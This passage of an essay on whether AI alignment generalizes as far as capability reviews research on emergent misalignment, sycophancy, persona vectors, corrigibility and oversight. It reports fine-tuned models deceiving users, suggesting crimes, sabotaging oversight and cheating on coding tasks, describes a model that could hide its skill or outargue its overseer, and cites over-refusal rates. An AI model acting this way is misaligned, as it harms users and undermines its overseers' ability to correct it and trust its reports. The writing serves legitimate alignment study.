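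The explanation most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects the person. For example, it has to include how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it changes what she will pay for wine by less. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments that this explanation is longer, but leave the claim as a conjecture.

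People nevertheless agree surprisingly often about what others want. *Normative assumptions* points out that almost everyone regards the effect of the irrelevant number as a bias rather than a value. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. In the chess player's case, we assume that people who know which moves are bad don't choose them when trying to win. She needs that knowledge to lose reliably to beginners, so we decide that she is losing on purpose.

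*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine closer to the problem of corrigibility. The machine presses one button until an outside observer presses a switch, and then it presses another button instead. It may want to do whatever the switch indicates, or it may want only to press the first button and be overridden by the switch. An operator who saw it change buttons on command could describe it either way.

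Looking inside an agent may help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he has the unlikely hand. The code for the first Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, whereas the code for the second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the code would show which motive she has, provided that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really does represent it.

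The same problem comes up when a model fails in a new situation. Suppose the bookkeeping model from earlier doesn't report a mistake in a hospital's accounts. Either it missed the mistake, so its skill did not generalize, or it noticed the mistake and kept quiet, so its honesty did not generalize. Its silence alone doesn't show which happened, but its developers can give it the same page and ask it to list every error. If it now lists the mistake, they have good evidence that it was able to find it the first time. This inference assumes that the model has the same skill in both cases, a much weaker assumption than a full account of its goals and planning would need.

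Calling the model aligned whenever the accounts come out right would avoid the problem, but any bookkeeping mistake would then count as misalignment, even if the model was honest. Where good results take skill, alignment in this sense could not generalize further than capability.

### Alignment that takes skill

Alignment is partly a matter of capability. Suppose a manager tells a bookkeeping model to close the March accounts but leave disputed invoices open. A model that can't work out which invoices are in dispute will fail to do what she wants, even if its goal is to follow her instructions. Similarly, telling the truth requires some knowledge of it, and having a low impact requires some ability to predict the effects of one's actions.

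Refusing dangerous requests also takes skill. *Scaling Arabic Safety Alignment by Regime Discovery* reports 130 runs with five models, tested on 12,077 Arabic prompts. Training on refusals alone made the models refuse harmless requests too. Training on a mixture of examples raised the refusal of unsafe prompts to between 90 and 93 per cent, but only after careful tuning, and the models still refused 14 to 23 per cent of the harmless ones. A model can refuse every unsafe prompt by refusing everything, but to answer the harmless ones it needs to recognise which prompts are unsafe, and better understanding of Arabic would presumably help with that.

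An agent's effective capability also depends on what it is inclined to do. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggests that the capability an agent brings to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. On this view, a brilliant programmer who keeps drifting away from a task has little effective skill at it. A test that scores only finished programs would record this as a lack of capability, although the programmer's inclinations are part of the cause.

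This overlap is one reason to expect scores on safety tests to rise with scores on capability tests. It also makes part of the original claim trivially false. An AI's understanding of instructions is one of its capabilities, so it will generalize exactly as far as they do. The claim that alignment generalizes less far must therefore be about the rest of alignment, which is whether the AI acts on what it understands.

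### Models without a separate goal

Even a chess program's goal is hard to separate from its knowledge of chess. A program that cannot search to the end of the game has to score unfinished positions, for instance by counting a queen as worth nine pawns. This score contains a good deal of knowledge about what tends to win, even though a programmer might call it the program's goal. Nobody writes a separate score into a trained neural network. Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle, with no distinct part that holds the goal.

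Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how far the failures of present models resemble the pursuit of a wrong goal. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much individual attempts differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when all the error is bias, as in a model that picks the same wrong answer every time, to 1, when all the error is variance.

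In programming tasks, they recorded which of a set of automatic tests each attempt passed. For a single test and 30 attempts, their formula gives these values:

| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included 500 programming problems, multiple-choice questions from GPQA (science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, one set at a time, and took three answers with each.

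The most consistent finding in the Anthropic hot mess paper was that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Harder questions also take longer, so to control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each GPQA question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation unrelated to the models, which is that a long argument can make a plausible case for more of the answer options than a short one can.

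Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, it tended to rise with model size, but this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47 thousand and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

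This would be a case of alignment improving faster than capability if bias measured misalignment and variance measured incompetence. But *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a lack of propensity. The small networks kept missing the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path. There is no reason to think they had learned a different objective, since all their training data came from a program with a single objective.

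The critic also points out that a model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance would have high error-incoherence even if it rarely failed. As the table shows, error-incoherence for a single test is the pass rate, so it rises as a model gets better, with no change in what the model aims at. This doesn't explain the finding about length, since the longer attempts were not noticeably more successful. A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had been confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

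The answers about safety show what the lack of a clean goal might look like. Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers from sample to sample when asked the same question about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest they found, so it isn't typical. Still, anyone testing whether the model's acceptance of shutdown generalizes would first have to decide whether it accepts shutdown in this case. One could describe its disposition as accepting disconnection about half the time, without assuming a goal behind it.

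Hägele and colleagues also divide bias itself:

$$\text{Bias}=\text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}}+\text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first term is the gap between what a model does on average and what its training rewarded. The second is the gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers intended. They worry that the second would dominate if models became good enough to remove the first term and the variance. They think the second gap was negligible in their own tasks, which had clear right answers. Their results are therefore little evidence for or against the acquisition claim, which is largely about that gap.

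### Changing one without the other

Developers can also try to change a model's capabilities without changing its alignment. In 2025, researchers compared seven ways to do this. They called the goal selective generalization, meaning that training improves a model's capabilities broadly without making it broadly misaligned.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always right, so the assistant always agreed. After training, the model was better at these problems and at finding remainders, which the examples never explicitly mentioned. But it also became more sycophantic, agreeing more often with users who were wrong about mathematics, capital cities and medical advice. The researchers counted agreement as sycophantic only if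 the model gave the right answer when asked directly, which excluded cases where it didn't know the answer.

To prevent this, they had a small amount of extra data in which an assistant corrected users who named the wrong capital city. Mixing these examples into the training was not enough. Giving them much more weight reduced the unwanted behaviour but also reduced the gain in capability. A penalty for changing the model's answers on the extra data worked better:

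$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the extra data, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities for each answer $y$ have moved from the old model's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The model has to learn the task while continuing to respond to the examples in $A$ as it did before. This method beat more sophisticated ones, but every method involved some trade-off between capability and alignment.

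That trade-off doesn't show that a model good at arithmetic must be sycophantic. The users in the training data were always right, so always agreeing with them fitted the data as well as checking their answers did. Adding corrections of wrong answers about common divisors reduced the sycophancy on those problems, but adding corrections about more distant subjects didn't. The researchers deliberately kept the extra data narrow, because developers can't cover every situation either. Results also varied widely between runs.

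Their other experiment used harmful medical advice, because training on it can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They tried to get Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice but good answers about everything else, with about 300 examples of good conduct as the extra data. The same penalty worked best here. Giving bad medical advice is more a disposition than a skill, so this experiment mostly tested whether training can confine one disposition to one subject.

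Better methods may weaken the trade-off. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes small add-on sets of weights that temporarily strengthen an unwanted trait during training. If the trait is already strong, training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn it. For the same reduction in unwanted traits, this method preserved more of the wanted learning than prompting or penalties did.

Anthropic found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour their developers used earlier in training. So the examples of good behaviour in the fine-tuning did not determine the models' values by themselves.

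### Which separation the comparison needs

Every version of the claim requires capability and alignment to be distinct concepts, because otherwise there would be nothing to compare. The orthogonality thesis separates capability from final goals. To separate capability from alignment in the wider sense, we first have to exclude understanding what people want, which is itself a capability.

The reach claim also requires measuring capability and alignment separately. Researchers have to be able to show that, in the same new situation, a model can do something and doesn't do it. In the sycophancy test, they did this by asking the same question with and without a mistaken user. Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not rule out such tests, because the tests don't have to recover the model's whole reward function. But the tests do rely on the model showing its skill when asked directly, and a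 model that hid its skill would look incapable rather than misaligned.

The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment does not require the two to be causally separable. An incandescent bulb cannot give off light without heat, yet its light is visible across a field while its heat is hardly noticeable a few metres away. Similarly, a model's skill and honesty could rise and fall together throughout training and still hold over different ranges of situations.

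The acquisition claim is that training can produce the skills without the values, so it requires a causal separation in only one direction. It does not require that developers be able to change the values without affecting the skills, although that would be useful for repairing a model. The effort claim requires more. To say that general honesty takes more effort to train than general skill, we have to know how much of the training went into each, which is hard to determine when a single batch of examples can improve a model's arithmetic while making it sycophantic.

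## Can alignment generalize the way a skill does?

A model's skill and its honesty can extend to situations that training never covered only if something makes each of them carry over. It is fairly clear what does this for skills, but people disagree about what would have to carry over for alignment, and about whether anything would correct a model's alignment if it were slightly wrong.

### Why skills transfer

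Skills transfer partly because tasks share structure. In double-entry bookkeeping, every payment appears once as a debit and once as a credit, so the two totals must agree. The same rule applies in shops and hospitals, so a model that can balance a shop's books already has most of what it needs to balance a hospital's. A trick specific to shops, such as expecting sales to peak in December, doesn't transfer.

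The other reason is that success at almost any goal tests the skill. An honest accountant and an embezzler both need to get their sums right. The August 2026 essay written at Goodfire AI argues that alignment lacks this advantage, and it describes physics and logic as an "omnipresent supervisor". According to the essay, much of the learning comes from small details that the developers never considered, which are present in every line of a web page and every frame of a video game. A model gets a little smarter by learning to deal with these details, whatever the developers meant it to learn.

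Not all skills transfer. The cow detector failed on sand, and memorised chess openings don't help at poker. When people talk about general capabilities, they usually mean the skills that do transfer, so they may be comparing the broadest skills with good dispositions of every kind, including narrow ones. It would be fairer to compare general reasoning with a disposition of similar breadth, if there is one.

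### A relation to an outside standard

Alignment is a relation between what a system does and what some group of people want. Let $\pi(s)$ be what a model does in situation $s$, and let $W(s)$ be the set of actions those people would accept there. For situations drawn from a range $S$, a simple measure of alignment is

$$A(\pi,W,S)=\Pr_{s\sim S}\big[\pi(s)\in W(s)\big],$$

the share of situations in which the model does something acceptable. This measure is crude, because it counts a trivial lapse and a disaster equally. But it shows that alignment can fall in three ways: the model can change, the situations can change, or the people's wishes can change while the model stays the same.

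Suppose a shop owner wants her bookkeeping model to report every mistake, but later decides she only has time for errors of ten pounds or more. If the model keeps reporting every mistake, it no longer does what she wants, even though its disposition hasn't changed. Alignment can be lost this way because it depends on what she wants as well as on the model's disposition.

Skills, like alignment, depend on things outside the system, so this dependence alone doesn't prevent alignment from generalizing as a skill does. A tax adviser who knows last year's rules thoroughly gets worse at her job when parliament changes them. To keep up with such a change, a system must detect it and have a reason to adapt. The tax adviser finds out when the tax office rejects her returns, and she adapts because she wants it to accept them. The bookkeeping model may receive information about the owner's new wishes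 just as quickly, but whether it adapts depends on its goals.

### Four things that might carry over

How the model would behave in June, or in a hospital, depends on whether its training produced a habit, a goal, a concept of what people want, or a motive to follow that concept.

A habit ties a response to a kind of situation, and it can be very narrow. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* imagines a model that developers punish for lying about whether it finished a Python program on time. The model might learn not to lie about that without learning a general rule against lying. The bookkeeping model that reports mistakes only in shops may have such a habit.

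A goal is more flexible than a habit because the model can find new ways to reach it. A model that wants accounts to be free of mistakes will look for mistakes in a hospital's records too. But its goal is about the accounts, not the owner's wishes, so in June the model has a reason to ignore her or talk her out of the change. A goal can therefore work better than a habit in new situations but worse when people's wishes change.

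With a good concept of what the owner wants, the model would understand the change in June and could guess how she would feel about a borderline case. Understanding alone wouldn't make it act on her wishes, but if it also had a motive to follow the concept, it would leave out the small errors without retraining. This combination is probably the closest thing in alignment to a general skill, but if the concept is mistaken, the model will follow the mistake. It could also steer the owner toward wishes that are easier to satisfy, unless it has some motive not to manipulate her.

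Real models may not contain any of these in a tidy form. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that this might not matter. If present systems behave well in new situations because of "a complex tangle of strange alien drives", more powerful systems could plausibly behave as well or better for similarly strange reasons. The essay compares such systems to image models, which classify pictures in somewhat non-human ways and make mistakes on specially altered images that wouldn't fool a person, but may still be reliable enough to use. This is a reasonable argument for expecting good behaviour in situations like those already observed. It gives less assurance about very different ones, because nobody knows which features of a situation the strange drives respond to.

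### A bad logarithm and a bad desire

The Goodfire AI essay's case against alignment generalizing like a skill depends on comparing a model that has a false rule about logarithms with one that has a desire to make people dependent on it.

Suppose the first model needs the base-10 logarithm of 50, which is about 1.70. The false rule turns this into 2.70, the logarithm of 500, so the calculated load on the model's suspension bridge is ten times too large. This figure conflicts with others, crashes a program that uses it, or makes the simulated bridge behave absurdly in a storm. The model traces the problem to the logarithm and recalculates it, perhaps before any of this appears in its written reasoning.

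The model makes the correction without a trainer stepping in, because it is trying to design a bridge. The author treats this as a kind of feedback that a model generates for itself whenever it pursues a goal, but adds that the flaw must be small enough for the model to still think clearly and notice that something is wrong.

The other model acquired its desire because raters who were meant to reward niceness gave slightly higher scores to flattery. It also wants to do things that seem nice, so, as with the logarithms, it has learned both something its developers wanted and something they didn't.

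Suppose this model sees that one user no longer makes any decision without asking it. Judged by the desire alone, this is a success. The model's present values determine what it does about the desire. It might keep the desire, drop it, or combine flattery and niceness into a new trait that leads to entirely different behavior. The author describes this process as correction toward a fixed point of the model's current goals. It might make the model's values more consistent, but not necessarily closer to what the trainers intended.

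Suppose a model has learned a false rule about logarithms and a desire for users to depend on it. It needs a motive to correct either one. A model that is trying to build a stable bridge has a reason to fix the rule, but one with no use for logarithms could keep it forever. Almost any motive would give a model a reason to get logarithms right, whereas only a few particular motives would make it give up its desire for dependent users.

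This version of the argument also has exceptions on both sides. A false belief can last if nothing the model does ever tests it, such as a belief about the distant future. And a bad desire can conflict with a good one. If the second model valued its users' wellbeing as well as seeming nice, seeing a user who could no longer decide anything alone would give it a reason to change. The essay's model has no such reason, because its training replaced niceness with the appearance of niceness. Only evidence from real training could show how often enough of the intended value remains to give a model such a reason.

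### Feedback from people

Developers can correct a model's values where the world doesn't. Kumar's list includes the reply that preference data correct a model's values just as reality corrects its beliefs. The Goodfire AI author accepts that such data have an effect, but only where somebody has provided them. If the raters miss something, the model gets no signal about it, and if they reward the wrong thing, they train the model in the wrong direction. Any mismatch that remains when supervision ends will tend to stay.

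One response is to supervise AIs in a wider range of situations. *Broadening the training set for alignment* expresses the hope that an AI's ethical judgement could generalize as well as that of some humans, and notes that broader training is a classic way to make neural networks generalize better. Developers could add new kinds of decisions, such as whether to evade human control or what to do with an opportunity to run the world, and set the decisions in more varied contexts. This treats alignment much like a skill that needs varied practice. However, the essay warns that such training could backfire if it amounted to lying to a highly intelligent system.

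If progress is gradual, as a commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* expects, developers can also add whatever one generation of models lacked to the next generation's training data or written description of good behaviour. For the model that wants users to depend on it, this would help only if somebody noticed the dependence and recognised it as a problem.

The Goodfire AI author writes that people have to work every bit of alignment into an AI "with our own hands". AI systems can now do some of that work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that developed training methods against failures such as deception and sycophancy. On average, these methods closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 20 per cent for methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers. Anthropic also found that the agents' best method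 still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and that the trained model remained safer in a separate audit with longer conversations.

These results are evidence against the idea that alignment must always take a lot of human labour, but weaker evidence that alignment corrects itself. The agents were trying to raise scores on safety benchmarks, which depend on a prior definition of good behaviour. If the benchmark had mistakenly rewarded flattery, agents that were good at raising the score would presumably have produced a more flattering model.

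### A learned motive to be corrected

Another reply to the essay is that a model could learn to want correction and would then help to correct itself. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that an agent can have this motive even if it knows its overseer's preferences only roughly. It would still know that the overseer wants it to understand those preferences better, so it would help to improve its understanding. Many slightly different starting points would then lead to the same place, as water from anywhere in a basin runs to the bottom. Soares saw such an attractor for capabilities but none for alignment, and Christiano's argument describes a possible one.

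*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility a model's main goal. The model would aim above all to empower certain designated people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it. It would value staying switched on only as a way of keeping them in control. If it noticed a desire in itself to make users dependent, it would have a reason to tell its principals and let them decide what to do. The desire would still not make any of its predictions fail, but the model would now be looking for differences between its own desires and its principals' wishes.

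The Goodfire AI author answers that somebody first has to instil such a motive, and cleanly enough that it dominates the model's decisions. This matters because the desire to be corrected can itself be slightly wrong. Suppose the developers meant the model to want what its principals would choose if they understood the situation, but it wants the principals' approval instead. It would then keep getting better at winning approval, and if its users are delighted with it, it may see nothing to report. The motive would lead the model to correct errors in how it pursues its target, but not an error in the target.

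Jeremy Gillen makes a more detailed case in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. One of his examples is an agent that seeks the approval of an overseer it imagines. If the imagined overseer stays simple while the agent gets smarter, the agent can easily win arguments against it. If the agent consults the overseer only on topics the overseer knows more about, the overseer eventually becomes irrelevant. And if the agent imagines a real mentor in great detail, it learns the mentor's blind spots and can do things the mentor would reject on reflection but wouldn't notice. Each version of the agent could look corrigible for a long time.

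An agent that sincerely wanted to report its flaws might not be able to find them. Gillen points out that people can have desires they don't know about until the means to satisfy them are within reach. An AI that tried to predict what its values would lead it to do in very different conditions would be speculating, just as its developers would.

He contrasts this kind of corrigibility with Yudkowsky's original idea, in which an AI somehow understands that it may be flawed and so accepts correction. That understanding would have to survive as the AI learned more. Gillen compares this to the difficulty faced by a rule utilitarian, someone who follows rules because doing so generally has the best results. If she becomes fully confident in her judgement of each case, she has no reason to follow a rule when breaking it looks better. An AI would similarly have to stay unsure about certain parts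 of its reasoning while becoming confident about most other things. Gillen thinks this is possible in principle but would be an impressive achievement in a realistic general reasoner.

The reply still weakens the essay's conclusion. Alignment would correct itself in a model with a good enough motive to be corrected, so the dispute is about how good that motive has to be. Gillen believes that the usual process of testing and patching is nearly certain to fall short. He bases this on flaws that a hypothetical AI could have without failing any test, though he acknowledges that searching for such flaws can exaggerate the danger by turning up very implausible ones.

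### Knowing what people value

A model's knowledge of human values does not show that its alignment has generalized. Language models often give sensible answers to moral problems that are unlike anything in their training. But Soares wrote in 2022 that a model's ability to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions is "not much evidence either way" about how hard alignment is.

His point is easier to see with some elementary probability. Suppose a model either cares about human values or merely knows what they are. A correct answer to a moral question changes the odds as follows:

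$$\frac{P(\text{cares}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{knows only}\mid\text{correct})}=\frac{P(\text{cares})}{P(\text{knows only})}\times\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{cares})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{knows only})}$$

If both kinds of model give correct answers equally often, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. We would learn more from wrong answers, because a model that doesn't know what people value can't reliably act on it.

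*Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* illustrates the gap with a Republican employee whose company makes him attend diversity training. He understands the material and gives the answers he needs to pass the test, but his beliefs don't change. Soares compares chimps with squirrels. Chimps follow and learn from human cues more easily, but if somebody made both species far more intelligent, so that they understood genetic fitness, he sees no reason to think the chimps would be more likely to get rid of their hunger and eat purely for the sake of fitness.

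*A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* expects the same gap in language models, because they learn to imitate people. On this view, the models understand human ethics in more detail than any single person and can follow it if they want to, but nobody can rely on them to do so "if push comes to shove". People are unreliable in the same way, and the essay suggests that the techniques and incentives society uses to control human behaviour would probably also work on AI systems with abilities similar to humans'.

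Knowledge may still make a good disposition easier to extend. Training could produce a long list of special cases, or it could connect a model's behaviour to the concept of human values it already has, in which case the disposition could apply as broadly as the concept does. Anthropic taught models descriptions of their intended behaviour before fine-tuning them. The descriptions changed which values the models adopted from the same fine-tuning and improved how they generalized from it. This is some evidence that what a model understands affects how broadly its dispositions apply. But the models were still fine-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show that understanding alone would have changed their dispositions.

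To tell whether a model cares about doing the right thing or only knows what the right thing is, researchers need cases where caring would lead to different behaviour than knowing alone. These include situations where doing the right thing conflicts with another goal the model is pursuing, and situations where the model has reason to believe that nobody will find out what it does. Ordinary questions about ethics rarely involve either.

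### When "alignment generalizes" makes sense

The phrase "alignment generalizes" has a definite meaning once the speaker specifies whose wishes count and what is changing. In the simplest case, the wishes $W$ stay the same and the situations change from $S$ to $S'$. Alignment generalizes if $A(\pi,W,S')$ stays high, provided that $W$ covers the new situations. Either a sufficiently broad habit or a goal could keep it high.

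A speaker may instead mean that the model adapts when people's wishes change from $W$ to $W'$. The model whose goal was faultless accounts would fail this test in June, although it might pass the first test in every hospital in the country. Passing isn't always better, however. If the owner decided to commit fraud, a model that followed her wishes would be aligned with her and help, while one with a fixed commitment to honest accounts would be aligned with society at large and refuse.

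The phrase can also refer to a model's reasons. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* distinguishes a model that behaves well in situations people can check from one that behaves well for the right reasons, which would let people be confident about situations they can't check. In this sense, the motive has to carry over to new situations. Good behaviour should follow, though a model with the right motive can still do harm through ignorance.

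Finally, alignment could generalize the way the skill with logarithms did, by recovering from a flaw. A model can correct nearly any error in its rule about logarithms, as long as it can still think clearly. But nobody has measured how large an error in its values a model can start with and still end up with the values its developers intended, through its own efforts and theirs.

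## Is alignment one property or a bundle of separate dispositions?

The bookkeeping model had one good disposition to keep or lose, honesty about mistakes. Developers usually want at least five. They want a model to be honest, avoid helping with serious harm (harmlessness), follow instructions, accept correction and shutdown, and stay within its authorized scope, using only the access and powers people have given it.

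Honesty, following instructions and respecting limits on access are different dispositions by definition. Honesty and following instructions conflict when a shop owner asks a model to help commit fraud, and a model could keep honest accounts while copying itself onto a server it has no permission to use. But these dispositions might still occur together in practice, just as tall people tend to be heavier although height and weight are different things.

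### Five dispositions at 95 per cent

Suppose each of the five dispositions holds in 95 per cent of new situations. The share of situations in which all five hold depends on whether they fail in the same ones. If the failures are independent, the share is

$$0.95^5\approx 0.774,$$

or 77 per cent. If all five always fail together, it is 95 per cent. If no two ever fail together, it is 75 per cent, because five lots of 5 per cent add up to 25. Mixed cases fall in between. For example, if 3 per cent of situations upset all five dispositions at once and the other failures are independent, all five hold in about 87 per cent.

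Suppose the model can balance the books in 95 per cent of the same situations. Each disposition also holds in 95 per cent of them, but all five hold together in only 77 per cent. Someone who calls a model aligned only when all five hold might conclude that capabilities generalize further than alignment, even though the gap comes from comparing one skill with five dispositions.

To choose between 77 and 95, we need to know whether one model's failures occur in the same situations. Researchers have mostly measured instead whether models that score well on one disposition also score well on others, or whether training that changes one disposition changes others. Strong links of either sort make it more likely that failures coincide but don't guarantee it.

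### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that the dispositions are connected is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a request for Python code with code that had security holes and didn't mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes deceived users, gave malicious advice or talked about harming people, even when the questions had nothing to do with code. Models trained on secure code did not do this.

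The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that it was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well.

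Training a model to write insecure code also changes what it says about robbing banks, so the dispositions are not wholly separate. Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, suggested in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that a chatbot plays the part of an assistant, and that fine-tuning changes the assistant's character. Someone who sneaks security holes into code but is otherwise kind and honest would be very odd, and few such characters appear in the text that models learn from. A generally malicious assistant also fits the examples and is more probable to begin with. Evans stressed that this is not a full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very narrow habits.

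### Persona features and persona vectors

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. Of the 2.1 million features, they picked out the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the ordinary model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar in four open-weight models. Amplifying single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent, and steering the other way returned misaligned models almost to normal.

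A persona vector is a simpler way to find a trait inside a model. Researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite, average the model's internal activity over each set at one layer of the network, and subtract:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes work from 2025 that found persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Adding a multiple of a trait's vector $v$ to the model's activity while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. These vectors also predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality, and researchers could use them to control the change.

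This shows that one internal change can affect behaviour on many subjects, but not that alignment is a single property, since evil, sycophancy and hallucination each had their own vector. The features in Wang and colleagues' study also had different effects. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, whereas amplifying a sarcasm feature did increase falsehoods. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice to give harmful advice. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on coding tasks, it became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often, yet it scored zero on their main test of misalignment.

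### How strong is the link?

Emergent misalignment is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They gave the models 240 unfinished sentences to complete, in eight categories such as deception and seeking power, and had another AI model grade the completions. Only two of the twelve became significantly more misaligned in each of two training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights.

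Even the models that became broadly misaligned learned to write insecure code first. In five of seven cases, stopping training early avoided the broader misalignment while preserving at least 90 per cent of the model's progress on the coding task. So a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned, at least for a while.

The rates are uncertain. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same responses in several reasonable ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unusual data. Training on unpopular tastes in art and design led to misalignment in 5.9 per cent of coherent responses, and training on toilet-related themes did so in 4.5 per cent. Some of what looks like a malicious character may therefore be a general disturbance that any odd training would cause. *What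 Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

One of Evans's experiments comes closest to showing whether failures coincide. His team trained a model on recipes that were normal, except that those with fish or seafood also included something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. If honesty, harmlessness and the rest all fail when a prompt involves the sea and hold otherwise, the share of situations in which all five hold is closer to 95 per cent than to 77. To check this, researchers would have to score each disposition separately on the same prompts.

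Good traits can also spread. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with examples meant to teach beneficial traits. The resulting model did better than an equally trained model without these examples on 44 of 53 independently designed alignment tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was also less deceptive when using tools, which the added examples did not cover. This is probably the best evidence here that several good dispositions can improve together, although the model did no better on the other nine tests.

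### Do models that are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest?

Another approach is to compare many finished models, as psychologists compare people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever accounts for this the *g* factor. Researchers can use factor analysis and related methods to search for a few hidden variables that would explain why scores rise and fall together.

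*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 37 alignment behaviours, using 904 scenarios in which behaving well has a downside. A single component explained 60 per cent of the variation between models, eight times as much as the next largest. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that didn't rise with the others, and its link to that component was close to zero.

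*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight existing safety tests and found, by contrast, that one factor explained only 47 per cent of the variation and fitted poorly, while three explained 77 per cent. The paper calls the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01). The name "truthfulness" may be imprecise, however, because one of the two tests behind that factor measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

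The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a test of instruction-following that penalises models for refusing harmless requests. Models that scored higher for harmlessness on two leading tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on this one, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Petrova and Burden's grader rewarded responses that were both appropriate and helpful, so a model would gain less by simply refusing.

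Petrova and Burden's single component could have other explanations. It correlated at 0.72 with a general index of capability, so it may partly reflect skill at understanding the scenarios. Developers who take alignment seriously may also train for all the behaviours at once, which would make the scores rise together even if nothing inside a model connected them. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility, and that 24 models are few for 37 behaviours.

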